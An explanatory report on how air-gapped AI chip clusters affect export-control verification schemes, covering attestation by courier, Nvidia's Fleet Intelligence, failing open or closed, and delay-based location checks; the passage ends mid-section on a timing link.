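# Air-gapped AI clusters and chip governance mechanisms that depend on network contact

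## What an air gap cuts off

An air-gapped AI cluster is a group of AI chips, often thousands in one building, with no network path to the outside world. These chips are used to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the United States restricts who may buy them. Several proposals would require an exported chip to send information about itself after sale, show roughly where it is, or stop working unless its permission is renewed. Many of these proposals depend on messages passing between the chip and an outside party. An air gap blocks those messages from traveling over a network, but it affects some proposals less than others because some messages can be carried by hand on a disk.

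### Why governments want to check chips after sale

US export controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022, apply mainly at the point of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably learn who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. Smuggling typically starts with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In October, the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced an indictment alleging that one business owner smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent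 of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). The width of that range suggests how little anyone knows about where chips go after they are sold.

The other reason is that the alternatives are blunt. A government that cannot check individual chips can still restrict whole countries, and on 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that reliable evidence of location could let companies keep selling to such third countries, but that confidence might have to be extremely high before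 any government rolled back existing controls. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume an ability to verify end use and detect diversion after sale but do not provide it. Some evidence of location may now come from other sources. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, for non-US "neoclouds" (specialised firms that rent out AI chips), and that congressional leaders have cleared the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill.

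### Air gaps and weaker kinds of isolation

The standard definition of an air gap, in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, is that two systems have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. When a working group on network security discussed this wording in 2022, one proposal was to add "or wirelessly", since two systems linked by radio would meet the definition without being isolated. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) defines the term as a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation. An air-gapped AI cluster therefore has no network path, wired or wireless, to outside networks, and data crosses only when people carry it. The chips inside still exchange data with each other at full speed, and large training runs depend on this internal traffic.

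Unlike an air-gapped site, a firewalled site is physically connected to outside networks, and a device on the connection drops traffic that the operator's rules forbid. IBM's *What is an air gap?* treats the air gap as a layer of defence in addition to firewalls. An operator can usually open a firewall to a single outside address without rebuilding anything, so if a firewalled cluster cannot respond to a governance check, the reason is normally the operator's policy.

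Some sites use a one-way gateway, also called a data diode, which is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Dell, which sells equipment for isolated sites, describes a setup where data can enter but not leave. Operators can also install the device in the opposite direction, so that logs can get out but commands can't get in. A site with a one-way gateway is isolated but not fully air-gapped. Other sites have only an intermittent link, such as a satellite connection for an hour a day. They can complete any check that a permanently connected site can, as long as the check can be delayed until the next connection.

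### The chip's key and the verifier

The verifier is the outside party that wants evidence about the chips, such as the chipmaker, a regulator or an auditor. The operator is the organisation that runs the cluster. Because a verifier may have no reason to trust the operator's claims, most schemes rely on a secret key, a long number stored inside each chip that should never leave it. The chip uses the key to sign statements about its identity and firmware (attestation), and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names such a key as the main security requirement for one kind of location check, and adds that it is unclear whether current chips could withstand physical attempts to extract it.

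An air gap does not invalidate a chip's signature, even if someone reads the signed statement from a disk a month later. But the signature alone does not show when or where the chip produced it, and this causes much of the difficulty with isolated clusters.

The mechanism that collects or signs the evidence can run at different levels of the system. Software on the host server, which houses the chips, is the easiest to deploy and also the easiest to remove, because the operator administers the server. Fleet Intelligence runs at this level. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as a light program, with no built-in GPS or remote off switch, that runs on the customer's servers, collects basic data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service managed by Nvidia.

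Firmware is code that runs on the chip's own small controllers, and the manufacturer can revise it after sale. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggested using firmware updates to add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. Ansari is more doubtful about how far firmware can be relied on. Current chips already count their own operations, but those counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging, not for use against a hostile owner. Fixed hardware means circuits and keys set in the silicon at the factory, which no later update can change. The committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would allow mechanisms at any of these levels, as well as physical ones.

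Who can still change the rules on an isolated cluster depends on whether they are set in software, firmware or fixed hardware. New software or firmware has to be carried in by hand, and the operator may choose not to install it. Rules fixed in hardware don't have to be delivered, but the chip's designers have to decide years ahead what it will do when it gets no response over the network.

### Five things a scheme may need from a network

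A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 AI chips, lawfully exported from the United States to a third country, would fill 1,250 servers at eight chips per server, a common arrangement. Diversion on this scale is plausible. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, by the researcher Erich Grunewald in Transformer, describes smuggled shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000. A scheme for checking the cluster may need up to five things from a network.

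An air gap prevents a verifier from sending chips a fresh challenge over the network. A challenge is a random number that the chip must include in its signed reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as new. A courier can bring challenges on a disk instead, and at 32 bytes each, a set for 10,000 chips takes up only 320 kilobytes. But the verifier then knows less precisely when each chip signed. If the courier leaves on a Monday and returns with the replies the following Monday, they prove that each chip signed at some moment in those seven days, but not that it was in the cluster's building at that moment.

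Evidence also has to travel out of the cluster. A person can easily carry signed reports out on a disk, just as they can carry challenges in, but only with the operator's consent. Security policy may make that consent hard to get, even from an operator with nothing to hide, because many isolated sites exist to keep data from leaving and their guards look for disks that have been inside. Fleet Intelligence, as World Journal describes it, depends on this outward flow.

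Location checks that time a chip's response do not work across an air gap, even if a courier carries the messages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes sending a cryptographic challenge to the chip and measuring how long the response takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the challenge. If a courier takes the challenge in and brings the reply back a day later, the maximum is about 13 billion kilometres, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth. An accurate clock inside the chip would not help, because the interval would still include the courier's journey. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that location checks of this type may require an internet connection, and they certainly require a live two-way connection to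 the server that does the timing.

Anyone judging a signed report also needs current reference and revocation data, meaning a list of firmware versions that count as sound and a list of keys the manufacturer has withdrawn, for instance after a theft. If the verifier judges reports outside the site, these lists never have to cross the gap. An operator might prefer to have a machine inside do it, so that no detailed evidence leaves. The lists must then come in by disk, and they become outdated between deliveries. With a monthly courier, a key withdrawn the day after a delivery is still accepted inside the site for about four weeks. Isolated systems commonly have this problem. TechTarget's *air gapping* notes that administrators have to fetch and install each update manually, and that the software falls out of date if they become lax.

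In some designs, the chip also needs a renewed signed licence to keep running normally. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a licence, signed by a regulator, that could hold the chip's identity and an expiry date, and notes that a physical drive could deliver it to an air-gapped chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a similar claim for licences that allow a fixed amount of computation. A disk can carry these licences, but some designs also need outbound traffic. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the chip first generates a random number, and the licence is valid only for that number. The number must leave the site before the licence can be issued, so a site that lets nothing out cannot use the design. A scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also depends on outbound messages, because chips periodically send certificates and lose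 some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in the expected time.

A one-way gateway can replace the courier for some of these items, depending on which way it points.

| What the scheme needs | Disk carried by a person | Inward gateway | Outward gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | Yes, with a delay of hours or days | Yes | No |
| Evidence | Yes, if the operator lets the disk out | No | Yes |
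| Timed exchange | No | No | No |
| Reference and revocation data | Yes, but stale between deliveries | Yes | No |
| Renewed permission | Yes | Yes, unless the chip must first send a request | No |

### Failing open and failing closed

Sooner or later some check will not complete, because the courier is late or the disk is unreadable. A chip that fails open keeps working when this happens, like the card terminals in some shops that accept small payments while the line to the bank is down. A chip that fails closed stops or runs under some restriction, like a cash machine that pays out nothing when it has no connection to the bank. Either setting can be sensible, since the shop risks only a few small payments while the bank would risk all the cash in the machine.

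CNAS's 2024 proposals include a fail-closed design, in which a security module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and any required licence were up to date. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes another, in which thousands of small circuits would each withhold some necessary function without recent authorisation. *Toward a Global Regime* allows for a severe slowdown as an alternative to shutdown. Fleet Intelligence fails open because it has no off switch. If its reports stop, the chips keep running, and any consequence has to come from people, for example through a telephone call or an inspection. A grace period, the time a chip may go without a successful check before anything happens, delays the effect of a fail-closed design but does not make it fail open.

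### Three reasons for silence

The verifier may hear nothing from the 10,000 chips because the operator built the site without an outside connection and said so from the start. Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* distinguishes critical systems that their owners disconnect for security from systems that stay offline because of cost or poor connectivity, and a declared site like this could be offline for either reason. The verifier can plan for the lack of contact by recording serial numbers on delivery and agreeing on a timetable for couriers. It would then expect silence between visits and have reason to ask about a missed one.

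A cluster can also start out connected, pass its checks for a year, and then lose contact because the host state, the country where it is located, orders the operator to disconnect it. The verifier's record of passed checks ends that day. The operator may be willing to cooperate but have no lawful way to do so, since a government that can order the disconnection can also block couriers. If the chips fail closed, meaning they stop working when they can't complete their checks, they will eventually shut down and the operator won't be able to fix the cause. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the principal threats to governing AI through its hardware. A host state would understandably want to know whether chips fail closed before allowing them in.

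Some or all of the 10,000 chips may instead have gone to a site that the verifier does not know about. That site may have an internet connection and lack contact only with the verifier. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent example. Bloomberg reported finding hardware from Nvidia's Blackwell generation in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that the servers had originally gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer. Smuggled chips can also receive licences carried on disk if the original buyer keeps requesting them and passes them on. A verifier who relies on carried licences therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the chips are still where the buyer claims.

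## Remote attestation on an isolated cluster

Nvidia's recent AI chips can sign statements about themselves, but Nvidia built the feature for customers who rent computing power, not for export officials. Before sending patient records to someone else's servers, a hospital might want to know that the chips are genuine and that the owner has not altered their firmware. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes this kind of attestation as part of confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a customer's work from everyone else on the machine. Under export control, an outside party wants to check on the owner instead. The cryptography is the same in both cases, but a verifier checking an air-gapped cluster lacks the connection to the chip that the hospital has.

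### One attestation, step by step

The verifier starts by generating a number, called a challenge, and sending it to the server that houses the chip. *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes this as a common way to establish that evidence is fresh, and specifies how a device can request the challenge. Whether or not the device requests it, the challenge has to travel from the verifier to the chip.

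The chip then measures its firmware. A measurement is a short number computed from the code, and any change to the code would change the number. According to a developer's outline in the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the request goes to the driver on the host server, which asks a small processor inside the chip for the measurements. That processor signs them together with the challenge, using a key unique to the chip. Measuring and signing both happen inside the machine, so an air gap doesn't affect them.

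The reply comes with a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a real Nvidia chip. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed the first, and this certificate chain continues up to a root certificate that the verifying software already trusts. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users whose root certificate file is missing to reinstall the software, which implies that the file comes with the installation. A computer with no network can therefore check the chain's signatures.

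The verifier needs to know that a real chip signed the measurements and what their values should be. Nvidia publishes the expected values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. Each check needs one manifest for the driver and another for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the chip, and both must match the versions the chip is running. The verifying software normally downloads the manifests from an Nvidia server.

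The software also has to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It contacts a second Nvidia server, which reports whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists one revocation status for the chip's own certificates and one for those behind each of the two manifests. The software puts a fresh random number into each of these requests too, so one attestation includes several smaller challenges that Nvidia's server has to answer.

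The last step is a pass-or-fail verdict with a list of detailed findings. The party requesting the verdict can add its own conditions. For instance, under the sample policy in Nvidia's *Command Reference*, a chip passes only if secure boot is on and the debugging features are off.

| Step | Where it happens | Does it normally need an outside server? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Verifier | Yes, the verifier's own |
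| Measurement of firmware | Chip | No |
| Signature | Chip | No |
| Certificate chain | Verifying software | No, once the root certificate is installed |
| Comparison with reference values | Verifying software | Yes, Nvidia's manifest server |
| Revocation check | Verifying software | Yes, Nvidia's certificate status server |
| Verdict | Verifying software | Only if Nvidia's online service does the judging |

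### Verifying online or on the operator's machine

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service evaluates a chip's evidence entirely in the cloud. The server submits the evidence, and the service fetches the manifests, checks for revocation and returns a verdict signed by Nvidia, which anyone can check later. Nvidia discloses in its *Introduction* to the service that it also collects the IP address behind each request and the chip's unique identity. The IP address gives Nvidia a rough idea of where the machine connects to the internet, which the chip's signed evidence does not include. Nvidia would not get this information if a courier delivered the evidence on a disk.

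The alternative is a local verifier, which makes the same comparisons on the operator's own machine. Nvidia's documentation is unclear about how well this works offline. *Integration Options* recommends local verification for air-gapped environments and describes it as having "zero network dependencies after initial setup", but a table on the same page rates its network dependency as medium. *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists Nvidia's manifest and revocation servers among the components. Most likely, local verification works offline only if the operator has already stored the necessary data. Nvidia's *Configuration Guide* includes an option to keep manifests in a folder on the local disk. An operator who installs the local verifier on an isolated machine without storing this data will probably find that it tries to contact Nvidia's servers and fails.

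For sites that need more than this, Nvidia sells Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the manifests and revocation answers on the operator's premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* lists air-gapped systems among its intended uses and says that customers need an agreement with the company first. Nvidia rates Trust Outpost's network dependency as "none" and its complexity as the highest of the three options. The "none" rating can only apply to the moment of checking, since the stored copies have to come from Nvidia at some point.

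An online attestation service can depend on another company's service, as Intel's does. An AI server contains an ordinary processor as well as AI chips, and a customer may want both to attest. Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence from an Intel processor but forwards the evidence from an Nvidia chip to Nvidia's service. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no verdict at all, and the challenge may expire during a long delay. An operator who opened a connection only to Intel would still depend on Intel's connection to Nvidia.

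### How stored data ages

Each manifest describes a particular version of the firmware or driver and stays correct for as long as the cluster runs that version. A site that updates its firmware twice a year needs new manifests only twice a year, and they can arrive on the same disk as the update. According to notes on a wiki of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, Nvidia's manifest server sends no instructions about how long to keep a copy, so whoever stores it decides.

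Revocation answers go out of date much faster. A sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* was valid for 24 hours from the early morning of 11 September 2024. If that is typical and the courier takes two days to reach the site, the answers expire before they arrive. A stored answer also cannot contain a random number that the local verifier has just chosen. On a plain reading of Nvidia's definitions, it would therefore fail the freshness test even on the day it was issued.

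The operator of an isolated cluster therefore has to decide whether to accept old revocation responses or let every check fail. Most would probably accept them. Nvidia advises anyone with a revoked certificate to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement, but an isolated operator would learn of the revocation only with the next delivery of revocation data.

Local verification is mainly useful to the operator, who can use it to check that a chip is not counterfeit or that nobody tampered with its firmware during shipping. An outside verifier learns nothing from it until a result leaves the site, and even then the local verdict is weak evidence, because it comes from software on a machine the operator administers. The chip's own signed reply is much stronger evidence, since the operator cannot forge it without the chip's key. A verifier should therefore ask for the signed replies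 and check them itself.

### Attestation by courier

Nvidia's command-line tool already supports the technical steps for remote attestation on an isolated cluster. It can collect evidence using a challenge that someone supplies, save it to a file, and check the file later on a different machine. Whoever checks the file must supply the same challenge. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the tool mentions offline use as one purpose of these files.

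The tool takes one challenge per run and returns a separate signed item for every chip in the server, so the example cluster needs only 1,250 challenges, one for each server. A round might go like this:

- On Monday, the verifier generates the challenges, records the date and gives the disk to a courier.
- The courier reaches the site on Wednesday. On Thursday, the operator's staff copy the challenges to the servers, and all 10,000 chips sign.
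- The site's security staff clear the outgoing disk on Friday. If each reply takes up 20 kilobytes with its certificates, the disk holds 200 megabytes.
- The verifier reads the disk the following Monday and judges the replies, using Nvidia's live servers for manifests and revocation.

The verifier then has revocation data that is current on the day it checks the replies, which a machine inside the site would not have. The replies are four days old, but the verifier can confirm only that they were produced during the seven-day round.

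A courier scheme must allow a week or more for a response to an attestation challenge, far longer than connected systems allow. In an example from the documentation of Keylime, an open-source attestation system, a challenge expires after five minutes. A dishonest operator can use the courier scheme's longer deadline to have the challenge answered somewhere else.

One-way gateways would narrow the window. If replies could leave through an outward gateway on Thursday, the window would shrink from seven days to three. With an inward gateway, the verifier could send the challenges on Thursday morning and read the disk on Monday, so the window would be four days.

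The longer gaps in attestation are between visits. If the verifier starts a seven-day round every 28 days, a chip could sign at the end of one round and the start of the next, 21 days apart, or at the start of one and the end of the next, 35 days apart. In general, the gap lies between the time from one round's start to the next minus the length of a round, and that time plus the length of a round. Doubling the courier's speed, so that a round takes three and a half days, lowers the longest possible gap from 35 days to 31.5. Keeping seven-day rounds but starting one every 14 days lowers it to 21. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore pay for more frequent visits before faster ones.

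### What the replies prove

A valid set of replies proves that these keys signed them after this date, and that the firmware measurements matched Nvidia's values at the time. Because each chip's certificate identifies it uniquely, the verifier can check the replies against the list of chips delivered. If only 9,960 of 10,000 chips reply, the missing 40 may be broken, away for repair or sold. The other replies don't help determine which, but someone at the site could check.

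The replies do not show where the chips are. A challenge is a number, and an operator who has moved the chips to another country can forward it there and return the answers well within seven days. Nvidia's current format has 31 detailed findings for each chip, and none of them is a location. The closest is an optional list of the chip's links to the switches inside its server. That might help show that chips delivered together are still connected to the same switches, but the list would be the same wherever the server was. Timing a reply can put an upper limit on a chip's distance, but only over a live connection.

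The replies also don't show what customers are running on the chips, because the measurements cover only firmware and drivers. A cluster training a prohibited model therefore returns the same results as one forecasting the weather. If someone extracted a chip's key, another device could send replies in its place.

Attestation by courier would still make some kinds of smuggling harder. A smuggler who sells chips and loses contact with the buyer would have no replies to hand over at the next visit. To hide the sale, the buyer would have to run the challenges every month and send back the answers for as long as the checks continued. An organised buyer could do this, but it would leave a continuing trail between the two parties. The scheme is therefore better at catching careless diversion than planned diversion, and the cases that most worry governments are probably planned.

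### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a deployed system of this kind. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by the time Nvidia announced its requirement for non-US neoclouds. The example cluster alone would add about a tenth to that total.

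A program on each server, called an agent, reads the chips' temperature, power use, errors and workload levels, and the state of the server and its network connections. It streams this data to Nvidia's cloud. By default, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*, the agent exports health data every minute, takes an inventory every hour and runs an attestation once a day.

For attestation, the agent collects signed evidence from each chip. According to Nvidia's launch post, the evidence goes to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. When the customer enrols a server, the agent stores the addresses it will send data to and the address it will get challenges from. The challenges therefore come from Nvidia over the network, so a server without a connection cannot get one.

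Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this attestation. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* states that the agent runs on the older Hopper chips without it. If the example cluster consisted of H100s, which are Hopper chips, Fleet Intelligence would report their temperatures but never check a signature from them. Nvidia's separate command-line tool can collect evidence from Hopper chips, though apparently only in confidential-computing mode, so an operator who wanted to use a courier might have to switch the whole cluster to that mode.

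The signed evidence does not include a chip's location. In the agent's published code, Nvidia's *attestation* (2026), each chip's record has seven fields, including its certificate, firmware version and challenge, but none for location, which has to come from other data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia developed a way to estimate location from telemetry and network delays, but does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Customers can also label a group of servers with a "compute zone" when they enrol it, but they type in that label themselves.

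According to Nvidia, the agent has no off switch for the hardware and is read-only, so it does not change the server's settings. The operator has full control over the agent, and Nvidia documents how to turn off the daily attestation, stop the agent or withdraw a server from the service. These features are ordinary for a management tool that customers choose to install, but they limit its use for verifying a customer who would prefer not to be checked.

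### Fleet Intelligence without a connection

The agent has an offline mode for sites with no network. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the operator sets how long the agent collects data and chooses the folder where it saves the results. A courier could carry these files out, but they contain readings in plain text, and Nvidia describes no signature that would tie them to a chip's key. An outside verifier would have to take the operator's word that nobody had edited them. Nvidia describes offline mode as a way to export telemetry and does not mention whether it also saves attestation evidence.

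Nvidia gives less information about what happens when an agent loses its connection. By default, the agent retries a failed export up to three times. The usage and configuration pages do not state what it does after the last attempt, or whether it sends the unsent data later. The section on failures in Nvidia's *Architecture* covers loss of the monitoring software and of access to the chips, but not loss of the network. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* treats a blocked connection as a fault and tells the customer to check the firewall so that the agent can reach the service.

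| Function | Default with a connection | Documented behaviour without one |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | Exported every minute | Up to three retries, then not stated |
| Inventory | Updated every hour | Not stated |
| Attestation | Once a day, with a challenge from Nvidia | Not stated, but no new challenge can arrive |
| Local storage | Keeps 24 hours of data | No separate rule given |
| Export to files | Off | The operator can turn it on |

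The default settings suggest that a long outage would leave a permanent gap in the record, because each export covers only the previous minute and the server keeps only the last 24 hours of data. If the host state disconnected the example cluster for a week, at least six days of readings would be gone from the servers when the connection returned, unless the operator had extended the storage period or saved the data to files.

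Nvidia probably could not tell a cut cable from an agent that the operator has stopped, because in both cases the data stops arriving. A courier who brings attestation challenges on a disk could help distinguish the two. The agent requires Nvidia's command-line attestation tool, so every server running the agent already has the software to answer such a challenge. Someone outside the cluster would still have to issue the challenges, record them and accept the replies, and Nvidia's instructions for the tool do not describe such a service.

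## Verifying location by signal delay

A signed reply identifies a chip but doesn't show where the chip was when it signed. In delay-based location verification, which US bills call ping-based, a trusted server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a fresh challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back.

### From a delay to a distance

Suppose the chip is d kilometres from the landmark. The challenge has to cover that distance, and so does the reply. If signals travel at no more than v kilometres per second, the round-trip time (RTT) cannot be shorter than 2d / v. Rearranging this gives an upper limit on the distance:

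d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 kilometres from the landmark. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time raises that limit by 100 kilometres.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. A verifier who cannot rule out a radio link on the route has to use this higher speed, which increases every distance limit by 50%.

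| Round-trip time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at radio speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km |
| 200 ms | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth |

The chip is nearly always closer than the limit, because cables bend, network equipment delays messages, and the chip takes time to sign. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which proposes a similar check for websites, cites earlier measurements in which the last stretch of network before a machine added the equivalent of about 5 milliseconds. If all of that falls within one round trip, a chip in the same city as the landmark could appear to be up to 500 kilometres away.

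A verifier could get a tighter estimate by subtracting a typical allowance for these delays, but the estimate would no longer be a guarantee. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that an adversary with a private cable could communicate consistently faster than a verifier would expect from ordinary internet traffic. A limit based on the full speed of light in fibre already allows for such a cable.

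### What an operator can and cannot fake

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Suppose someone moves the example cluster 3,000 kilometres farther from the landmark and leaves a relay in the original building. The relay cannot sign the challenge, because the keys are in the chips, so it has to forward the challenge and wait for the answer, which adds about 30 milliseconds over fibre. Internet congestion also adds time, so it too can only make a chip look farther away.

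A slow reply therefore proves very little. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence: a short delay places a chip near a landmark, but a long one does not show that the chip is outside a forbidden region, because the host can add delay at will. A smuggler and an honest operator with a poor connection could return equally slow replies.

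For export control, evidence that can only rule locations out may be enough, because the verifier mainly wants to know that a chip is not in a restricted country. If the nearest restricted border is 1,000 kilometres from the landmark, a reply over fibre in under 10 milliseconds rules that country out, while a slower reply is inconclusive. IAPS treats this anti-smuggling check as a narrower problem than locating a chip that could be anywhere, and illustrates it with ping data for Japan and China.

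With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and conclude that the chip is where all the circles overlap. The 2016 website check chooses three measuring servers that surround the claimed location. O'Gara and colleagues describe some methods that instead search for the single most likely point, given all the estimated distances. These methods are more precise when everyone is honest, but an operator can shift the point by delaying some replies more than others. Overlapping circles are safer because added delay can only enlarge them.

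The method locates whatever device holds the key. If someone extracted a chip's key and put it in a device beside the landmark, that device would return fast, valid replies while the chip ran elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant security hardware for AI chips, argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips.

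### Demonstrations, accuracy and cost

The IAPS design probably needs no new hardware on the chip. It consists of a software change, a network of secure landmarks and, ideally, a central registry recording who bought each chip and where it should be. IAPS estimates that such a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That would be at most $100 per chip even if the scheme served only the example cluster. The estimate presumably leaves out investigators to follow up suspicious results, who could easily cost more than the servers.

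IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. Much of this variation comes from the distance to the nearest landmark. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the method located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 kilometres in an area with many landmarks, but located an older V100, whose nearest honest landmark was farther away, only to within 298 kilometres.

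AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Commercial networks are already larger. The data company IPinfo reports more than 1,400 measurement points in 176 countries and territories (*ProbeNet Q3 2026 Expansion*, 2026). Its network shows that the coverage is affordable, although the points are not secure landmarks for export control. The network has also had gaps. Until recently, its nearest point to N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, was 1,071 kilometres away in Cameroon. A round trip between the two over fibre would take at least 10.7 milliseconds, so the upper limit on distance from that point could never have fallen below 1,071 kilometres.

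Developers have tried the method on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a later IAPS report, says that a "rudimentary version" has worked on Nvidia's H100. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also cites H100 demonstrations. Wider use would require a firmware update from the manufacturer. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that he did not think this would be much work for Nvidia, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years for ping-based tracking.

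The industry's position is less clear. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia has built software that estimates location from network delays, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company demonstrated it privately before release.

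How much that software proves depends on where the delay is measured. If a landmark measures the delay, the operator can only lengthen it. If software on the operator's server measures the delay and reports a number, the operator may be able to change the number. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) states that Fleet Intelligence signs its readings, including network delay, with the chip's certificate. Even if the signature covers the delay, it proves only that the chip signed that number, not that the number is correct.

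The most systematic comparison of methods for locating AI chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on network connections all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings.

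The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still calls the limitations of ping-based checks serious and recommends inspections as a supplement. An isolated cluster is an extreme case because its chips cannot answer a ping, so ping-based checks catch nothing there however much the verifier spends.

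### Why a courier cannot carry a delay

A disk can carry challenges and signed replies, but the courier's journey then becomes part of the measured delay. If the operator instead measures the delay inside the building and puts the result on the disk, that result is only the operator's claim. Even an honest measurement would give only the distance between two machines in the building, not the building's location.

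A one-way gateway doesn't solve the problem either. With an inward gateway, the landmark can send a challenge at a known moment but never receives the reply. With an outward gateway, a courier has to bring the challenges in advance. The landmark can then record when a reply arrived, but not when the chip signed it. The chip could have signed it days earlier and in another country.

An outward gateway might work if the chip stamped each reply with the time from a clock that the operator could not adjust. The landmark would then time a single journey, and the limit would be v × t, where t is the time between the stamp and the arrival. A given timing error would change the limit by twice as much as in a two-way measurement. If the chip's clock ran 1 millisecond fast, the limit would be 200 kilometres too small, and if it ran a few seconds fast, the calculated travel time would be negative.

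A quantum version of the method would need an even more demanding live connection, because photons as well as instructions would have to reach the device in real time. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) reports a NIST experiment in which two stations 195 metres apart checked the position of a device between them. One station sent the device a photon linked to another that the station kept, and both stations sent random instructions for measuring it. The device had to answer in time. Nobody can copy quantum information without disturbing it, so accomplices elsewhere could not share the photon and answer for the device. The stations therefore did not have to trust the device's hardware. One of the physicists expects practical use to be more than a decade away.

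### A link for timing, or a landmark inside the site

The operator could restore the method by opening a low-bandwidth connection used only for timing. One round for all 10,000 chips would require only about 1.3 megabytes, assuming a 32-byte challenge and a signature of roughly 100 bytes for each chip. The link could be a private cable to a landmark in a nearby city that gives the cluster no route to the internet.

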